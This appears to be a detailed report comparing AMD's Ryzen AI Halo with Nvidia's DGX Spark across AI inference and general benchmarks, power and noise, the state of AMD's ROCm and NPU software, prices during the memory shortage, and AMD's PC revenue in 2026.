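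These figures seem to include both input and output tokens. StorageReview measured 25 tokens per second on the Halo for a single Llama 3.1 8B request, but this hardware can't generate more than 16 per second with a 16-bit model of that size. If half the tokens in the first column are input, each of 64 people using GPT-OSS 120B would get 1.7 tokens per second from the Halo and 5.5 from the Spark. Both speeds are uncomfortably slow, so either machine suits a handful of simultaneous users much better than 64. With up to four simultaneous requests, the Halo kept pace with the Spark on the ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B.

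### Images, processor tests and video

Generating images is mostly arithmetic, so the Spark should be much faster. In Tom's Hardware's review of the Spark, it took just over 60 seconds per image with Flux.2 Klein 9B, and the Corsair with the Max+ 395 took about four times as long. The gap was just as wide when Tom's Hardware repeated the test with the Halo in July.

HotHardware found the machines much closer with two older models, Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-schnell. The Halo was the slowest of the three but needed only about three seconds per image. StorageReview's Halo took 55 seconds per image with Stable Diffusion XL in the Procyon benchmark. Image models refine a picture in repeated steps, and these tests probably used very different numbers of steps, so times can't be compared across reviews. AMD's GPU software may also run the older models better than the newer Flux.2.

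The Halo is faster than the Spark at ordinary computing. StorageReview's comparison is the cleanest because it ran both machines on Linux. In 7-Zip, the Halo compressed files 11% faster and decompressed them 38% faster. It compiled LLVM, a large programming project, in 432 seconds, while the Spark took 504. Addison ran the Halo on Windows and measured bigger 7-Zip leads of 39% and 85%. In Geekbench 6, a mixture of shorter tasks, Addison found the two machines level, while Tom's Hardware found a small lead for the Halo.

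The Halo's largest lead in Addison's tests was in video. Its CPU converted video to the H.265 format 3.6 times as fast as the Spark's, because programmers have spent years tuning that encoder for x86 processors. With the older H.264, the lead was only 22%. The Halo also has two dedicated video encoders to the Spark's one, and its combined speed across many streams was 3.4 times the Spark's. This would be useful to someone preparing large amounts of footage for an AI model.

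In HotHardware's test of embeddings for document search, the Spark and the Mac processed more than 100 sentences per second. The Halo processed 13 per second in small batches and 44 in larger ones, and failed on the largest. A Windows PC with an Nvidia RTX 5080 graphics card had the same problem, so the cause is probably the Windows software rather than AMD's GPU.

### Power and noise

Rated power is a poor guide to what these machines use. TechRadar's *AMD's rival to Nvidia's GB10 AI workstation* lists 120 watts for the Halo's chip and 140 for the Spark's, but the Halo used more in every loaded test that compared them:

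| Machine and reviewer | Idle | Under load |
|---|---|---|
| Halo on Windows, Addison | 31 W | 196 W |
| Halo on Windows, HotHardware | 33 to 35 W | 135 to 147 W |
| Halo on Linux, ServeTheHome | 11 to 13 W | Usual peaks of 98 to 144 W |
| DGX Spark, Addison | 27 W | 109 W with Gemma 4 12B, 53 W with GPT-OSS 120B |

By Addison's figures, the Halo uses 3.5 joules per token when running GPT-OSS 120B, and the Spark uses 0.9. If the Halo ran at the same speed but drew 140 watts, as it did in HotHardware's test, it would use 2.5 joules per token, still 2.7 times as much as the Spark.

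Addison's 196-watt reading looks high for a chip rated at 120 watts. His meter sat between the power adapter and the computer, so losses in the adapter can't explain the figure. When HotHardware measured up to 147 watts for the whole system, AMD's software showed the chip using about 120. Addison's machine may have been in a faster power mode. Tom's Hardware noted that the Halo has three modes, and that the faster ones use more power and make more noise, but didn't have time to compare them.

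At AMD's assumed electricity price of $0.15 per kilowatt-hour, a Halo that generated text nonstop for a year would cost about $110 to $190 more to run than a Spark. But most desktop machines are idle for most of the day, and ServeTheHome measured a Halo on Linux idling at less than half the Spark's power. Based on a rough estimate that combines the reviewers' figures, a Halo that ran GPT-OSS for two hours a day and idled the rest of the time would use slightly less electricity than a Spark.

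Reviewers disagree more about noise. HotHardware called the Halo silent when idle and measured 45 decibels under load, 12 inches from the rear vents. Addison described both machines as quiet. Tom's Hardware could hear the fans even at idle and complained of a high-pitched whine that the GB10 machines don't have. It also found the Halo significantly louder than the Dell when generating images. These accounts could all be accurate, because a sound meter doesn't measure how annoying a whine is and the reviewers may have used different power modes. None of the reviews reported a problem with heat. HotHardware recorded 76 °C inside the chip during a 90-minute test, well below the chip's 100 °C limit.

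### Networking and storage

The Halo has a 10-gigabit network port, and the Spark adds a 200-gigabit one. At full speed, the faster port could copy GPT-OSS 120B in 2.4 seconds instead of 49. The larger benefit is that several Sparks can work on one model. ServeTheHome runs models as large as Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, on a cluster of about nine GB10 machines. A model that size is far too large for any single machine of this type.

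Tom's Hardware says AMD has published instructions for linking Halos through the 10-gigabit port, but StorageReview considers that port too slow for clustering. ServeTheHome thinks the USB4 ports might connect up to three machines. It also guesses, without data, that 97% of GB10 owners own only one machine. The GB10's fast port adds to the price for those owners but gives them little benefit.

The Spark's drive also reads large files faster. StorageReview measured 13.4 GB per second on the Spark and 6.9 on the Halo, because the Halo runs its drive at the speed of an older connection standard. At these speeds, loading GPT-OSS 120B would take at least 8.8 seconds on the Halo and 4.6 on the Spark. The Halo responded faster to single small requests, and its drive is a standard size, so owners can easily replace it with one that holds more.

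### The verdicts and the buyers they fit

Tom's Hardware considered GB10 machines faster and easier to develop on, and recommended the Halo only to people already committed to AMD's software who also want Windows, AMD's support or access to the NPU. StorageReview recommended the Spark to developers who need the highest throughput or plan to build a cluster, and considered the Halo better for people who write software for ROCm or want one computer for AI and other professional work.

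HotHardware was more enthusiastic and gave the Halo its "Recommended" award, largely because of its price. The Halo would be its reviewer's first choice for a home server running GPT-OSS 120B. Addison called it an easy machine to recommend to individual developers and content creators, but said people who depend on long prompts or serve many users should consider its weaknesses.

These verdicts differ mainly because the reviewers imagined different buyers. A single user who chats with a model, or runs one agent with prompt caching, will notice little difference in speed, so Windows and the stronger CPU are good reasons to prefer AMD's chip. Someone who regularly gives a model new documents of 30,000 tokens or more, generates many images with recent models, or shares the machine with a team is better off with a GB10 machine if its price is anywhere near the Halo's.

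Buyers who choose AMD's chip can get it in cheaper computers than the Halo. Addison lists a Bosgame at $2,799 and a GMKtec at $3,399 with the same chip, memory and drive size as the Halo, although HotHardware called the Halo the least expensive compact AI workstation with 128 GB. The Halo was the fastest Max+ 395 machine StorageReview had tested. It beat HP's small desktop by less than 1% in Cinebench and finished a Stable Diffusion XL test in 17% less time. In one text test, it started answering in half the time but then wrote 20% more slowly. Tom's Hardware saw no real improvement over other computers with the chip. The Halo's higher price mostly pays for AMD's software package and support.

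In July, an Asus with the GB10 cost $3,999, the same as the Halo. In late November, Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) reported a price of $7,901 for the GB10 machines in stock. That is more than twice the price of the cheapest AMD machines, which makes the Spark's faster reading much harder to justify for a single user.

### Tests with 192 GB of memory

The published tests of the Max+ PRO 495, the chip in the second Halo, use a GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro with the same 192 GB of memory as that Halo. Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026) reports that ServeTheHome reviewed the machine on 30 November. With the dense Qwen3.8 27B, the EVO-X5 Pro was faster than GMKtec's older 128 GB machine, and its lead grew with more users. But an ASRock computer with the old Max+ 395 came very close. With Qwen 3.6 35B and many users, the new chip only tied with the old one, and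 ServeTheHome saw little reason to upgrade from a fast 395 machine.

This agrees with the calculation that the newer chip's faster memory can raise generation speed by at most 7%. In *GMKtec EVO-X5 mit AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495*, a November test for the German site ComputerBase, Rißka also considered the larger memory the only real difference between the chips.

The GMKtec drew up to 198 watts, and its chip peaked at 160, but running language models took less than half of the machine's full power. Addison's 196 watts for the Halo therefore seems even less typical of such work. ServeTheHome measured 41 to 42 decibels under load, about the same as the older GMKtec.

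The larger memory also makes slow prompt processing more noticeable, because people will use it to run larger models. Qwen3 235B, which fits only in the 192 GB version, uses 22 billion parameters per token. If the GPU reached a quarter of its peak, as the first Halo did with the dense 27B model, it would process about 350 prompt tokens per second. After submitting a new 32,000-token document, a user would then wait at least a minute and a half for the first word of the answer.

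## Software: what works on these machines and what does not

Reviewers got different speeds from the same Max+ 395 chip depending on the program they used, and one popular model wouldn't start in a program AMD had installed. A model can run only if several layers of software are compatible with it, the operating system and the chip.

### From the application to the chip

Suppose someone types a question into LM Studio, a program for chatting with local models. The request passes through four layers:

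1. The application shows the conversation and manages the model files. LM Studio does this for language models and ComfyUI for image generation.
2. The inference program contains the instructions for each family of models: which calculations to do, and in what order. LM Studio uses llama.cpp. ComfyUI uses PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building and running neural networks.
3. ROCm or Vulkan turns those calculations into code for the GPU. ROCm includes AMD's tuned libraries for neural networks. Vulkan is an industry standard that many games use, and it comes with ordinary graphics drivers.
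4. The driver, which works as part of the operating system, gives the program memory and passes its code to the GPU.

A model may not run if any layer of the software lacks support for it or for the GPU. A model with a new design won't run in llama.cpp or vLLM until that program is updated. Developers compile ROCm's libraries for particular GPUs, so a library with no version for a laptop's GPU won't work on that laptop, even if it works on a very similar chip.

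Memory settings can have the same effect. HotHardware's Windows version of the Halo arrived with 64 GB of memory assigned to the GPU and 64 GB to everything else. GPT-OSS 120B barely fits in the GPU's 64 GB, and Qwen 3.5 122B doesn't fit until the owner raises the GPU's share in AMD's driver software and restarts the computer. On Linux, AMD recommends reserving only 512 MB for the GPU, because the Linux driver can give it more memory as needed.

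llama.cpp can use either ROCm or Vulkan, so a user who has trouble with one can switch to the other. PyTorch on an AMD GPU normally needs ROCm. Image generation and model training therefore depend much more on the quality of AMD's software than chatting with a language model does.

### The January promises and what followed

At CES, AMD promised ROCm support for every Ryzen AI 400 chip, a ROCm 7.2 release for Windows and Linux, and a ComfyUI download with ROCm built in. It also announced an "AI Bundle" for Adrenalin, its graphics driver package. The bundle would set up PyTorch on Windows and popular programs for image generation and local language models in one installation.

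AMD (2026) released ROCm 7.2 for Ryzen and Radeon chips on Linux on 21 January, and its notes for version 7.2.1 (AMD, 2026) list the HX 470 and the Ryzen AI 9 465 as compatible. Notebookcheck reported that Windows users could install ROCm 7.2 alongside Adrenalin 26.1.1. AMD's *Use ROCm on Radeon and Ryzen* lists a Windows version of PyTorch that works with ROCm 7.2.1 on Ryzen AI processors.

AMD took longer to provide other software support. In *AMD ROCm 7.13 Released With Instinct MI350P Support, More Ryzen AI APUs*, Larabel welcomed official support for more Ryzen AI chips in May but thought it should have come closer to their launch. AMD's guide to memory settings for the Strix Point and Strix Halo chips appeared a year or more after the hardware, according to daily.dev's *AMD ROCm 7.2.2 Brings Optimization Guide For Ryzen AI*.

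AMD has since changed how it builds and releases ROCm. In August it went straight from the 7 series to version 10. AMD's *ROCm 10.0* describes a single automated process that builds and tests the software for data centre accelerators, graphics cards and Ryzen chips on both Windows and Linux. AMD plans a release about every six weeks. It published 10.1.0 on 5 October and the current version, 10.2.0, on 18 November.

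### The official support list

AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026) list all 13 Ryzen AI 400 and PRO 400 laptop chips, the Max+ 395, 392 and 388, and the three Max PRO 400 chips. ROCm officially supports Ryzen on Ubuntu and Windows 11 25H2.

The list doesn't include the desktop Ryzen AI 400 chips that AMD announced in March, or the embedded P100 and X100. ROCm may well run on them, since they reuse laptop silicon, but a company that wants to put one in a product should ask AMD to commit to supporting it. The notes point users of unlisted GPUs only to test builds that the community may have enabled.

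A listed chip doesn't get every program either. Each GPU has a code that tells developers which version of the software it needs, and AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.1.0 release notes* (2026) give the supported programs by code:

| GPU code | Chips | PyTorch | vLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| gfx1150 | HX 475, HX 470, Ryzen AI 9 465 | Windows, Linux | Linux |
| gfx1151 | All Max+ and Max PRO 400 chips | Windows, Linux | Linux |
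| gfx1152 | Ryzen AI 7 450, Ryzen AI 5 PRO 440 | Windows, Linux | Linux |
| gfx1153 | Ryzen AI 7 445, Ryzen AI 5 435 and 430 | Windows, Linux | Not supported |

The codes also help identify the silicon AMD used. The Ryzen AI 7 450 has the same code as the Krackan Point chips of 2025, so it probably isn't a partly defective Strix Point, as ServeTheHome had suspected. The 445, 435 and 430 have a code that none of the 300-series chips on the list has, so their GPU must differ from the older ones in some way, even though the published specifications look alike. Few owners of these cheap laptops are likely to miss vLLM support, because llama.cpp suits a single user better.

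The gaps matter more on the Halo, which AMD sells to developers. In the October notes, no Ryzen chip has official support for JAX or TensorFlow, two other toolkits for neural networks, or for SGLang, an alternative to vLLM. AMD also lists ROCgdb, its tool for finding errors in GPU programs, only for data centre accelerators and Radeon cards. AMD had promised that developers could move their work easily between a PC and the data centre. The list is consistent with that promise for programs written with PyTorch or vLLM, but a developer who uses JAX can't count on testing a program on a Halo before moving it to the data centre.

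### The Halo in reviewers' hands

The Linux version of the Halo runs AMD's own Linux distribution, based on Debian. In a July post, AMD (2026) calls it "AI first, Linux second". Some popular models come preinstalled. The Ryzen AI Developer Center opens at startup, manages updates and can restore the machine to AMD's last update or to its factory state. It also has a slider for the GPU's share of memory, set by default to 75%, or about 94 GB. Users have to raise that share before trying a model near AMD's limit of 200 billion parameters.

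AMD also publishes step-by-step guides, which it calls playbooks, for tasks such as writing code with a local model, editing images and translating speech. The guides are online, so owners of cheaper Max+ 395 machines can follow them too.

Tom's Hardware tested the Linux version of the Halo and liked Lemonade best. Lemonade, which AMD backs heavily, puts several inference programs and types of model behind one interface. The reviewer quickly got Qwen 3.6 35B running in it, and the model answered about as fast as in separate tests with llama.cpp. Lemonade also runs on many other AMD computers, so it isn't a reason to choose a Halo over them.

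The preinstalled vLLM, however, couldn't run the same Qwen model. Tom's Hardware didn't identify the cause, but llama.cpp ran the model on the same GPU, so the problem was probably in vLLM or its setup, not the chip. vLLM does run other models on the Halo, including those in StorageReview's tests.

ComfyUI worked, but adding new models to it was difficult. AMD seems to have installed it in a container, a sealed package with a program and everything it needs. An ordinary user couldn't simply copy files into its model folders. The ComfyUI playbook didn't list the location of those folders, although the general user guide did. AMD also encourages owners to change models in vLLM by editing a launch script, but the playbook omitted the script's location, and the reviewer found it by luck.

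AMD replied that the preinstalled programs are only there to support the playbooks, and that owners can install their own copies. That is reasonable for experienced developers, who would probably do so anyway. It is less helpful to beginners, who have the most to gain from a machine that comes ready to use. Tom's Hardware pointed out that what beginners learn on AMD's unusual setup may not carry over to a normal installation.

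HotHardware had a smoother time with two playbooks on Windows. In one, Qwen3 Coder 30B ran in LM Studio and built a simple website in a few minutes, though some of its text was nonsensical. Two requests nearly filled the 32,000-token context AMD recommended, and the reviewer advised at least 128,000 tokens for anything complex. In the other, the reviewer took about an hour to fine-tune a Qwen3 model using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model.

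Even so, HotHardware listed "ROCm on Windows Needs Refinement" among the Halo's drawbacks. The clearest evidence in its review is the unusually slow GPT-OSS 20B result.

Both reviewers preferred Nvidia's guides. HotHardware noted that they also cover scientific work such as RNA sequencing, while AMD's focus on agents, language models and images. Tom's Hardware also thought Nvidia's machines supported a wider range of applications.

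These reports come from two reviewers with one machine each, using the software of July 2026. One report is enough to establish that a guide lacks a folder path, because every reader gets the same guide. But the vLLM failure shows only that one version of the program didn't work with one model on one Halo. It doesn't show how often owners run into such problems, or whether they would have fewer with a DGX Spark.

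AMD has since updated the software. kernelcast's *AMD Ryzen AI Developer Platform salta a ROCm 10.0 y Linux 7.2* (2026) reports that the September update brought ROCm 10.0 to the Halo's Linux system and moved its kernel, the core of the operating system, from version 6.18 to 7.2. New versions of vLLM usually support more models, so the problem with Qwen 3.6 may be gone. AMD's current instructions, *Getting Started with vLLM*, also use a container. For a brand-new model, llama.cpp is probably the safer choice, since AMD said that Qwen3.8 27B worked with it on the day the model was released.

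### Software for the NPU

ROCm and Vulkan control only the GPU. On Windows, a program usually reaches the NPU like this:

1. A developer converts the model to ONNX, an open file format for neural networks, and usually quantises it.
2. AMD's compiler turns the model into a fixed plan for the NPU's tiles.
3. When the program runs, Microsoft's ONNX Runtime sends the calculations that AMD's software supports to the NPU and leaves the rest to the CPU.
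4. The NPU driver loads the plan and starts the work.

(The ROCm list also includes ONNX Runtime, but that version runs models on the GPU.)

The Linux kernel includes an NPU driver, but running a model on the NPU also requires software on top of the driver. In the forum thread *AI workloads finally supported on the Framework 13*, about a laptop with the older HX 370, a user wrote that Lemonade could combine the NPU and GPU only on Windows. On Linux, the user found, it offered nothing that people couldn't set up themselves with llama.cpp and ROCm. The software was at an early stage then, and AMD may have closed the gap since. Wang and colleagues programmed the NPU directly with open-source tools, which is practical for researchers but not for someone who just wants to run a model.

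The clearest examples of software that uses the NPU are these:

- Windows features for Copilot+ PCs, including camera effects such as background blur, live captions with translation, and Recall, which searches a record of what was on the screen
- Lemonade on Windows, which can divide a language model between the NPU and the GPU
- the example program in AMD's playbook on computer vision with the NPU
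- Procyon AI Vision, the benchmark AMD used at the launch

Advertising can make the list of programs that use the NPU look longer than it is. AMD (2025) promoted Belt, a program that applies AI to email and documents, as "powered by AMD Ryzen AI". The Ryzen AI brand also covers the CPU and GPU, so the label doesn't show that Belt uses the NPU.

Most large language models run on the GPU, partly because memory bandwidth limits token generation, so the NPU has no advantage there. On the Max+ chips, the GPU is also far more powerful, so HotHardware expected it to do most of the AI work. Developers also release most new models in formats that llama.cpp or PyTorch can use right away, while the NPU needs a specially prepared version.

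The NPU can help most with prompt processing, because the speed of that step depends on computing power. In Lemonade's combined mode, the NPU processes the prompt and the GPU generates the answer. This mode should be most useful on Ryzen AI 400 laptops, where even the largest GPU has less than half the computing power of the Halo's.

### Project Zenith

Project Zenith is a version of Windows 11 that Microsoft has preconfigured for programmers. The Halo was the first machine to get it, in November 2026. Microsoft's *Announcing Project Zenith* (2026) sets a minimum of 64 GB of unified memory and 250 GB per second of memory bandwidth, enough to run models of 30 billion parameters or more. The first Halo, with 256 GB per second, barely meets the bandwidth minimum, and no Ryzen AI 400 laptop comes close.

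Microsoft preinstalls programming tools and pins two of them, Visual Studio Code and Windows Terminal, to the taskbar. File Explorer shows hidden files, file extensions and full folder paths, and Microsoft has turned off Start menu tips and account notifications. These are ordinary settings and widely available programs, so the owner of another PC can reproduce most of the setup by hand.

For AI work, the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL) is more useful. It runs Linux programs inside Windows, and Microsoft recently added support for Linux containers. Windows users may be able to use it to run vLLM, which AMD officially supports only on Linux. But when AMD added WSL to its new ROCm build system in October, it called the feature a technical preview and left out tools for profiling and debugging. Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention changes to ROCm, so Zenith is unlikely to fix the problems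 HotHardware had on Windows. A buyer who mainly wants to run vLLM is still better off with the Linux version of the Halo.

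## Prices, deliveries and demand since the launch

In January, AMD gave a delivery date for each of its new PC products but no price for the Halo. Most of the products with documented arrivals came roughly on time. By then, a worldwide memory shortage was raising computer prices, and it affected machines with 128 GB or more the most.

### Delivery dates

StorageReview's *AMD Expands Ryzen Client Portfolio With New Ryzen AI 400* (2026) lists the January dates and the PC makers AMD expected to ship first. The table compares the dates with what followed:

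| Product | Promised date | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ryzen AI 400 laptops | First ones in January, more by the end of March | Reviewers had an Asus in January; AMD reported growing shipments for the first quarter |
| Ryzen AI PRO 400 laptops | First quarter | AMD reported a broad range from Dell, HP, Lenovo and Asus for the second quarter |
| Ryzen AI 400 desktops | Second quarter | AMD repeated the date in March but didn't confirm deliveries in its second-quarter results |
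| Max+ 392 and 388 machines | First quarter, from Acer and Asus | Reviewers tested an Asus laptop with the 392; the 388 is much harder to find in reviews |
| Halo, 128 GB | Second quarter | Orders opened in June, with store pick-up by 10 July |
| Halo, 192 GB | Third quarter (a later promise) | AMD launched it on 13 October |

It is hard to confirm from reviews that the laptops reached shops in January, because reviewers often get machines before shops do. Lisa Su told analysts in May that "Ryzen 400 mobile PC shipments ramped" during the quarter, according to Wccftech's *AMD Warns PC & Gaming Demand Will Decline In H2*, though the quoted remarks include no number. Supply was uneven across the series, since in late May Notebookcheck still had no review of a laptop with the top model, the HX 475.

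Business laptops seem to have come later than consumer ones. Notebookcheck published its first HX PRO 470 benchmarks in July, and Su didn't mention the wide choice of PRO 400 machines until August, in AMD's *Q2 2026 Advanced Micro Devices Inc Earnings Call* (2026). She didn't separate laptops from desktops, so it's unclear from her remark whether HP and Lenovo delivered the first desktops on time. AMD had also promised mobile workstations with PRO 400 chips from Dell, HP and Lenovo for the same quarter.

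AMD met its deadline for the Halo only if preorders count as deliveries. Su said the machine "went on sale in the quarter", which ended on 27 June. Lilly (2026) reported in *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Dev Kits Hit Retail With 128GB RAM* that the American computer chain Micro Center was taking preorders and expected to have the machines ready by 10 July. The two-week delay was minor, but the limited distribution mattered more. Micro Center offered only store pick-up at first, according to TweakTown's *AMD's Ryzen AI Halo AI mini PC launches in the US* (2026), so developers who didn't live near one of its stores had a good reason to buy another company's machine with the same chip.

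### Prices of the large-memory machines

The Halo cost $3,999 with either Windows or Linux. Nvidia had launched the DGX Spark at the same price in 2025, but by the time the Halo went on sale, the Spark's price had risen to $4,679, according to TweakTown, or $4,699 in the comparison of speed per dollar. The Halo was therefore about $700 cheaper at launch, entirely because Nvidia had raised its price.

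| Date | Machine | Chip | Memory | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Framework Desktop | Max+ 395 | 128 GB | $2,566 |
| Summer 2026 | Corsair AI Workstation 300, 1 TB drive | Max+ 395 | Similar to the Halo's | $2,699 |
| Summer 2026 | Bosgame, 2 TB drive | Max+ 395 | 128 GB | $2,799 |
| Summer 2026 | AMD Ryzen AI Halo, 2 TB drive | Max+ 395 | 128 GB | $3,999 |
| Summer 2026 | Nvidia DGX Spark | GB10 | 128 GB | $4,679 |
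| October 2026 | AMD Ryzen AI Halo, 2nd version | Max+ PRO 495 | 192 GB | $7,299 |
| Late November 2026 | Cheapest AMD machines | Max+ 395 | 128 GB | $3,500 |
| Late November 2026 | GB10 machines in stock | GB10 | 128 GB | $7,901 |

Corsair charged $700 more for a 4 TB drive than for a 1 TB drive, or about $233 per extra terabyte. At that rate, a 2 TB Corsair would have cost about $2,930, so the Halo carried a high premium of around $1,070 for preinstalled software and support.

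Between the summer and late November, the lowest price for a machine with the Max+ 395 rose by roughly 30%. The figures come from different models with different drives, so the direction of the change is more certain than its exact size. The price of GB10 machines rose much more, to $7,901, almost twice the Spark's launch price. But that was the price of the machines still in stock, and a seller with the last few can ask for more than most buyers will pay, so it may not reflect what people usually paid.

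Lilly reported in October that the 192 GB Halo starts at $7,299. That is $3,300 more than the first Halo, mainly for an extra 64 GB of memory, since the chip is nearly the same. The difference is about $52 per extra gigabyte. At that rate, the first Halo's 128 GB would cost $6,600, far more than the whole computer did in July. Memory probably became more expensive between the two launches, but AMD may also be charging extra for a capacity that no single GB10 machine offers.

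### How the memory shortage raised prices

Data centres and PCs often use different types of memory, but the same manufacturers make both and can shift some production from one to the other. When data centre companies buy more, less is left for PCs and the price rises. TweakTown blamed the Spark's price increase on short supplies of LPDDR5X, the soldered memory in these computers, and NAND, the flash memory in their drives.

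Higher memory prices reach some buyers later than others. Large PC makers usually buy memory under contracts that fix the price for a period, while companies buying on the spot market pay the current price. A laptop in a shop may therefore contain memory bought at an older, lower price, and laptop prices can keep rising for a while after the spot price stops rising.

Large-memory machines suffer most, simply because they contain more of it. An increase of $5 per gigabyte adds this much to the cost of the parts:

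- $80 for a laptop with 16 GB
- $160 for a laptop with 32 GB
- $640 for the first Halo
- $960 for the second Halo

The Spark's price rose from $3,999 to $4,679, an increase of $5.31 per gigabyte of memory if memory accounted for all of it. The actual increase for memory was probably smaller, because the drive also became more expensive.

The memory shortage is a problem for AMD's case for local AI. Memory size determines which models a computer can run, so the shortage raised the price of the part that separates a Halo from an ordinary mini-PC. Laptop makers can limit price increases by fitting less memory. Such a laptop would keep its full NPU rating but couldn't hold as large a model.

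For AMD as a whole, the same data centre boom is very profitable. Its data centre business made an operating profit of $2.88 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 34% (Blackwood, 2026, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*). The PC and gaming businesses together made $573 million, a margin of 15%. If AMD has to choose where scarce memory goes, these results strongly favour the data centre.

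Mark Papermaster, AMD's chief technology officer, told an investor conference on 1 December that he expects AMD's PC revenue to fall over the next year and sees an advantage in the memory this will free up for servers (Roach (2026), *AMD CTO says high RAM prices ‘will free up more memory’*). IT之家's *AMD预测2027年消费者业务下滑，正好优先保障服务器内存供应* (2026), in Chinese, adds that the decline should affect almost every PC product line and that some memory suppliers expect the shortage to last until 2030. Papermaster also insisted that AMD remains committed to PCs. However, PC makers generally buy their own laptop memory, so much of the memory freed up by AMD's weaker PC sales would go back to the market, where AMD's competitors can buy it too.

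If those suppliers are right, a cheaper 128 GB machine could be years away. A forecast that far ahead is uncertain, and suppliers benefit when customers believe it and sign long contracts.

### AMD's revenue from PC chips

AMD reports its PC processor revenue as a single "client" figure, which covers the 400 series, the older 300 series, the Max+ chips and ordinary desktop processors.

| Quarter | Client revenue | Change from a year earlier | AMD's main explanation |
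|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | $2.8 billion | +46% | Record Ryzen sales and more expensive models |
| Fourth, 2025 | About $3.1 billion | – | – |
| First, 2026 | $2.9 billion | +26% | Demand for Ryzen and a larger market share |
| Second, 2026 | $3.1 billion | +23% | Record revenue from laptop processors |
| Third, 2026 | $2.9 billion | +7% | Laptop processors |

The figure for the 2025 quarter comes from CRN's *AMD Notes ‘Sharp’ Sales Jump For CPUs And Instinct GPUs*, and the figures for the first two quarters of 2026 come from AMD's results for those quarters. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the year's total of $10.6 billion minus the other three quarters. AMD (2026) reported that total as a 51% increase on 2024.

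AMD's PC revenue has stayed near $3 billion a quarter since the end of 2025, before the 400 series went on sale. Its growth rate was high at the launch and then fell sharply, mainly because the earlier quarters used for comparison were stronger. So the new chips didn't lift revenue to a new level. They may have prevented a fall, since AMD needed something current to sell while Intel was launching Panther Lake, but these figures can't show whether they did.

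The third quarter of 2026 was weaker than its 7% year-over-year growth suggests. Client revenue fell by about 4% from the second quarter, compared with a rise of about 11% over the same period in 2025. PC companies normally stock up then for the autumn and the holidays, so the fall is a bad sign.

AMD had expected this, and its forecasts became more pessimistic during the year. In May, Su expected memory costs to reduce PC shipments in the second half (Tom's Hardware (2026), in *AMD expects 20% decline in gaming revenue*), but still expected AMD's client revenue to grow. In August, Jean Hu, AMD's chief financial officer, forecast "slight growth in client" (Tom's Hardware (2026), in *AMD doubles data center revenue year over year but gaming revenue plunged*). That was right compared with the year before, but not with the previous quarter. In November, Su said AMD was planning for worldwide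 PC unit sales to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2027, and expected AMD to do better than the market (Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). By December, Papermaster was forecasting a fall in AMD's own PC revenue.

These figures are a poor measure of how many people bought the new laptops, partly because AMD records revenue when it sells a chip to a PC maker or distributor ("sell-in"), which can be months before someone buys the finished computer ("sell-through"). Su told analysts in November that sell-through had slowed late in the third quarter and that AMD was holding back its own deliveries to keep stocks from building up. Earlier in the year, sell-in may have exceeded sell-through if PC makers bought chips early to build machines before memory became even more expensive.

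Revenue also depends on price. AMD credited part of its growth in 2025 and early 2026 to a "richer product mix", meaning customers bought more of its expensive chips. If the number of chips sold fell by 5% and the average price rose by 13%, revenue would still grow by 7%. Similarly, a company can gain share of revenue by selling more expensive chips while its share of computers sold stays flat. AMD claimed gains in market share in its first-half results but did not give a percentage.

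Sales to companies were the strongest part of the business. AMD said sell-through of PCs with Ryzen PRO chips grew by more than 50% in the first quarter, and reported similar growth in PRO sales for the second, with new customers in health care, technology, cars and finance. This fits Su's view that consumers are more sensitive to price. The growth doesn't show that these companies wanted AI, because PRO sales include older chips as well as the 400 series, and many companies had another reason to replace old PCs after Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 in October 2025.

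### Sales of the Halo and the embedded chips

Su called demand for the Halo "strong" in August but gave no sales figure. Her description is hard to interpret because one American chain had just begun to sell the product. AMD has since looked for more ways to reach buyers. It is working with the network equipment maker Cisco on a way for companies to manage groups of Halos. It also planned to start including a year of Hugging Face Pro, a paid subscription to the main website for open models, with each machine later in 2026.

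The Halo could sell well without visibly changing AMD's results. One percent of AMD's client revenue in the third quarter was $29 million, or about 7,400 machines at $3,999 each. AMD would have to sell more than that to bring in $29 million, because retailers keep part of the price. A few thousand sales a quarter would be a success among developers but would make up less than 1% of client revenue.

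AMD's embedded revenue rose by 6% in the first quarter and by 19%, to $977 million, in the second. Su credited part of the second-quarter growth to data centre and networking customers who use AMD's processors to manage their equipment. The largest new contracts she listed were also in fields such as networking, communications and aerospace, so the increase isn't evidence of demand for the P100 and X100 in cars or robots.

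### Why sales of AI PCs don't prove demand for AI

Jack Huynh, who runs AMD's PC business, said in March that the desktop PC was evolving "from a tool you use to an intelligent assistant". Sales of PCs with NPUs would rise whether or not buyers cared about this, because every Ryzen AI 400 chip has an NPU, including the cheapest four-core model, and so do the current laptop chips from Intel and Qualcomm.

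The "AI PC" share of laptop sales can rise even if no buyer wants AI. Suppose 100 people buy a laptop every year and choose only by price, screen and battery life. If 20 of the 100 laptops on sale have an NPU in the first year and 90 do two years later, the AI PC share of sales would rise from about 20% to about 90%. That increase would mostly measure how quickly chip makers had replaced their older products.

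Another reason Max+ sales are an unclear measure of demand for local AI is that the chips' large GPU is also good for games. AMD aims the 388 mainly at gamers, and the owner of a Max+ laptop with 32 GB of memory may well never have run a language model.

Better evidence would come from cases where buyers had a choice and AI cost them something:

- **The same laptop with and without a Copilot+ NPU.** If the two versions differed only in the NPU and its price, the sales of each would show how many people pay for it. AMD's HX 470 and HX 475 come close, because only their NPU ratings differ, but the gap of 5 TOPS is too small to tell buyers much.
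- **Max+ machines by memory size.** Few games or office programs need 128 GB, so people who pay for it probably want to run large models or do other specialised work. If they kept buying it as memory prices rose, that would be stronger evidence still.
- **Halo sales by quarter, with repeat orders.** A company that buys one Halo may only be curious. One that comes back for 20 has probably found a use for it.
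- **Use of the NPU months after purchase.** This wouldn't show why people bought the computer, but it would show whether the feature mattered to them afterwards.

Surveys can help too, but how much depends heavily on the question. People asked whether they are interested in AI features can say yes without committing to buy anything. It would be more informative to ask recent buyers why they chose their computer, before any mention of AI, and then how much extra they would have paid for the NPU.
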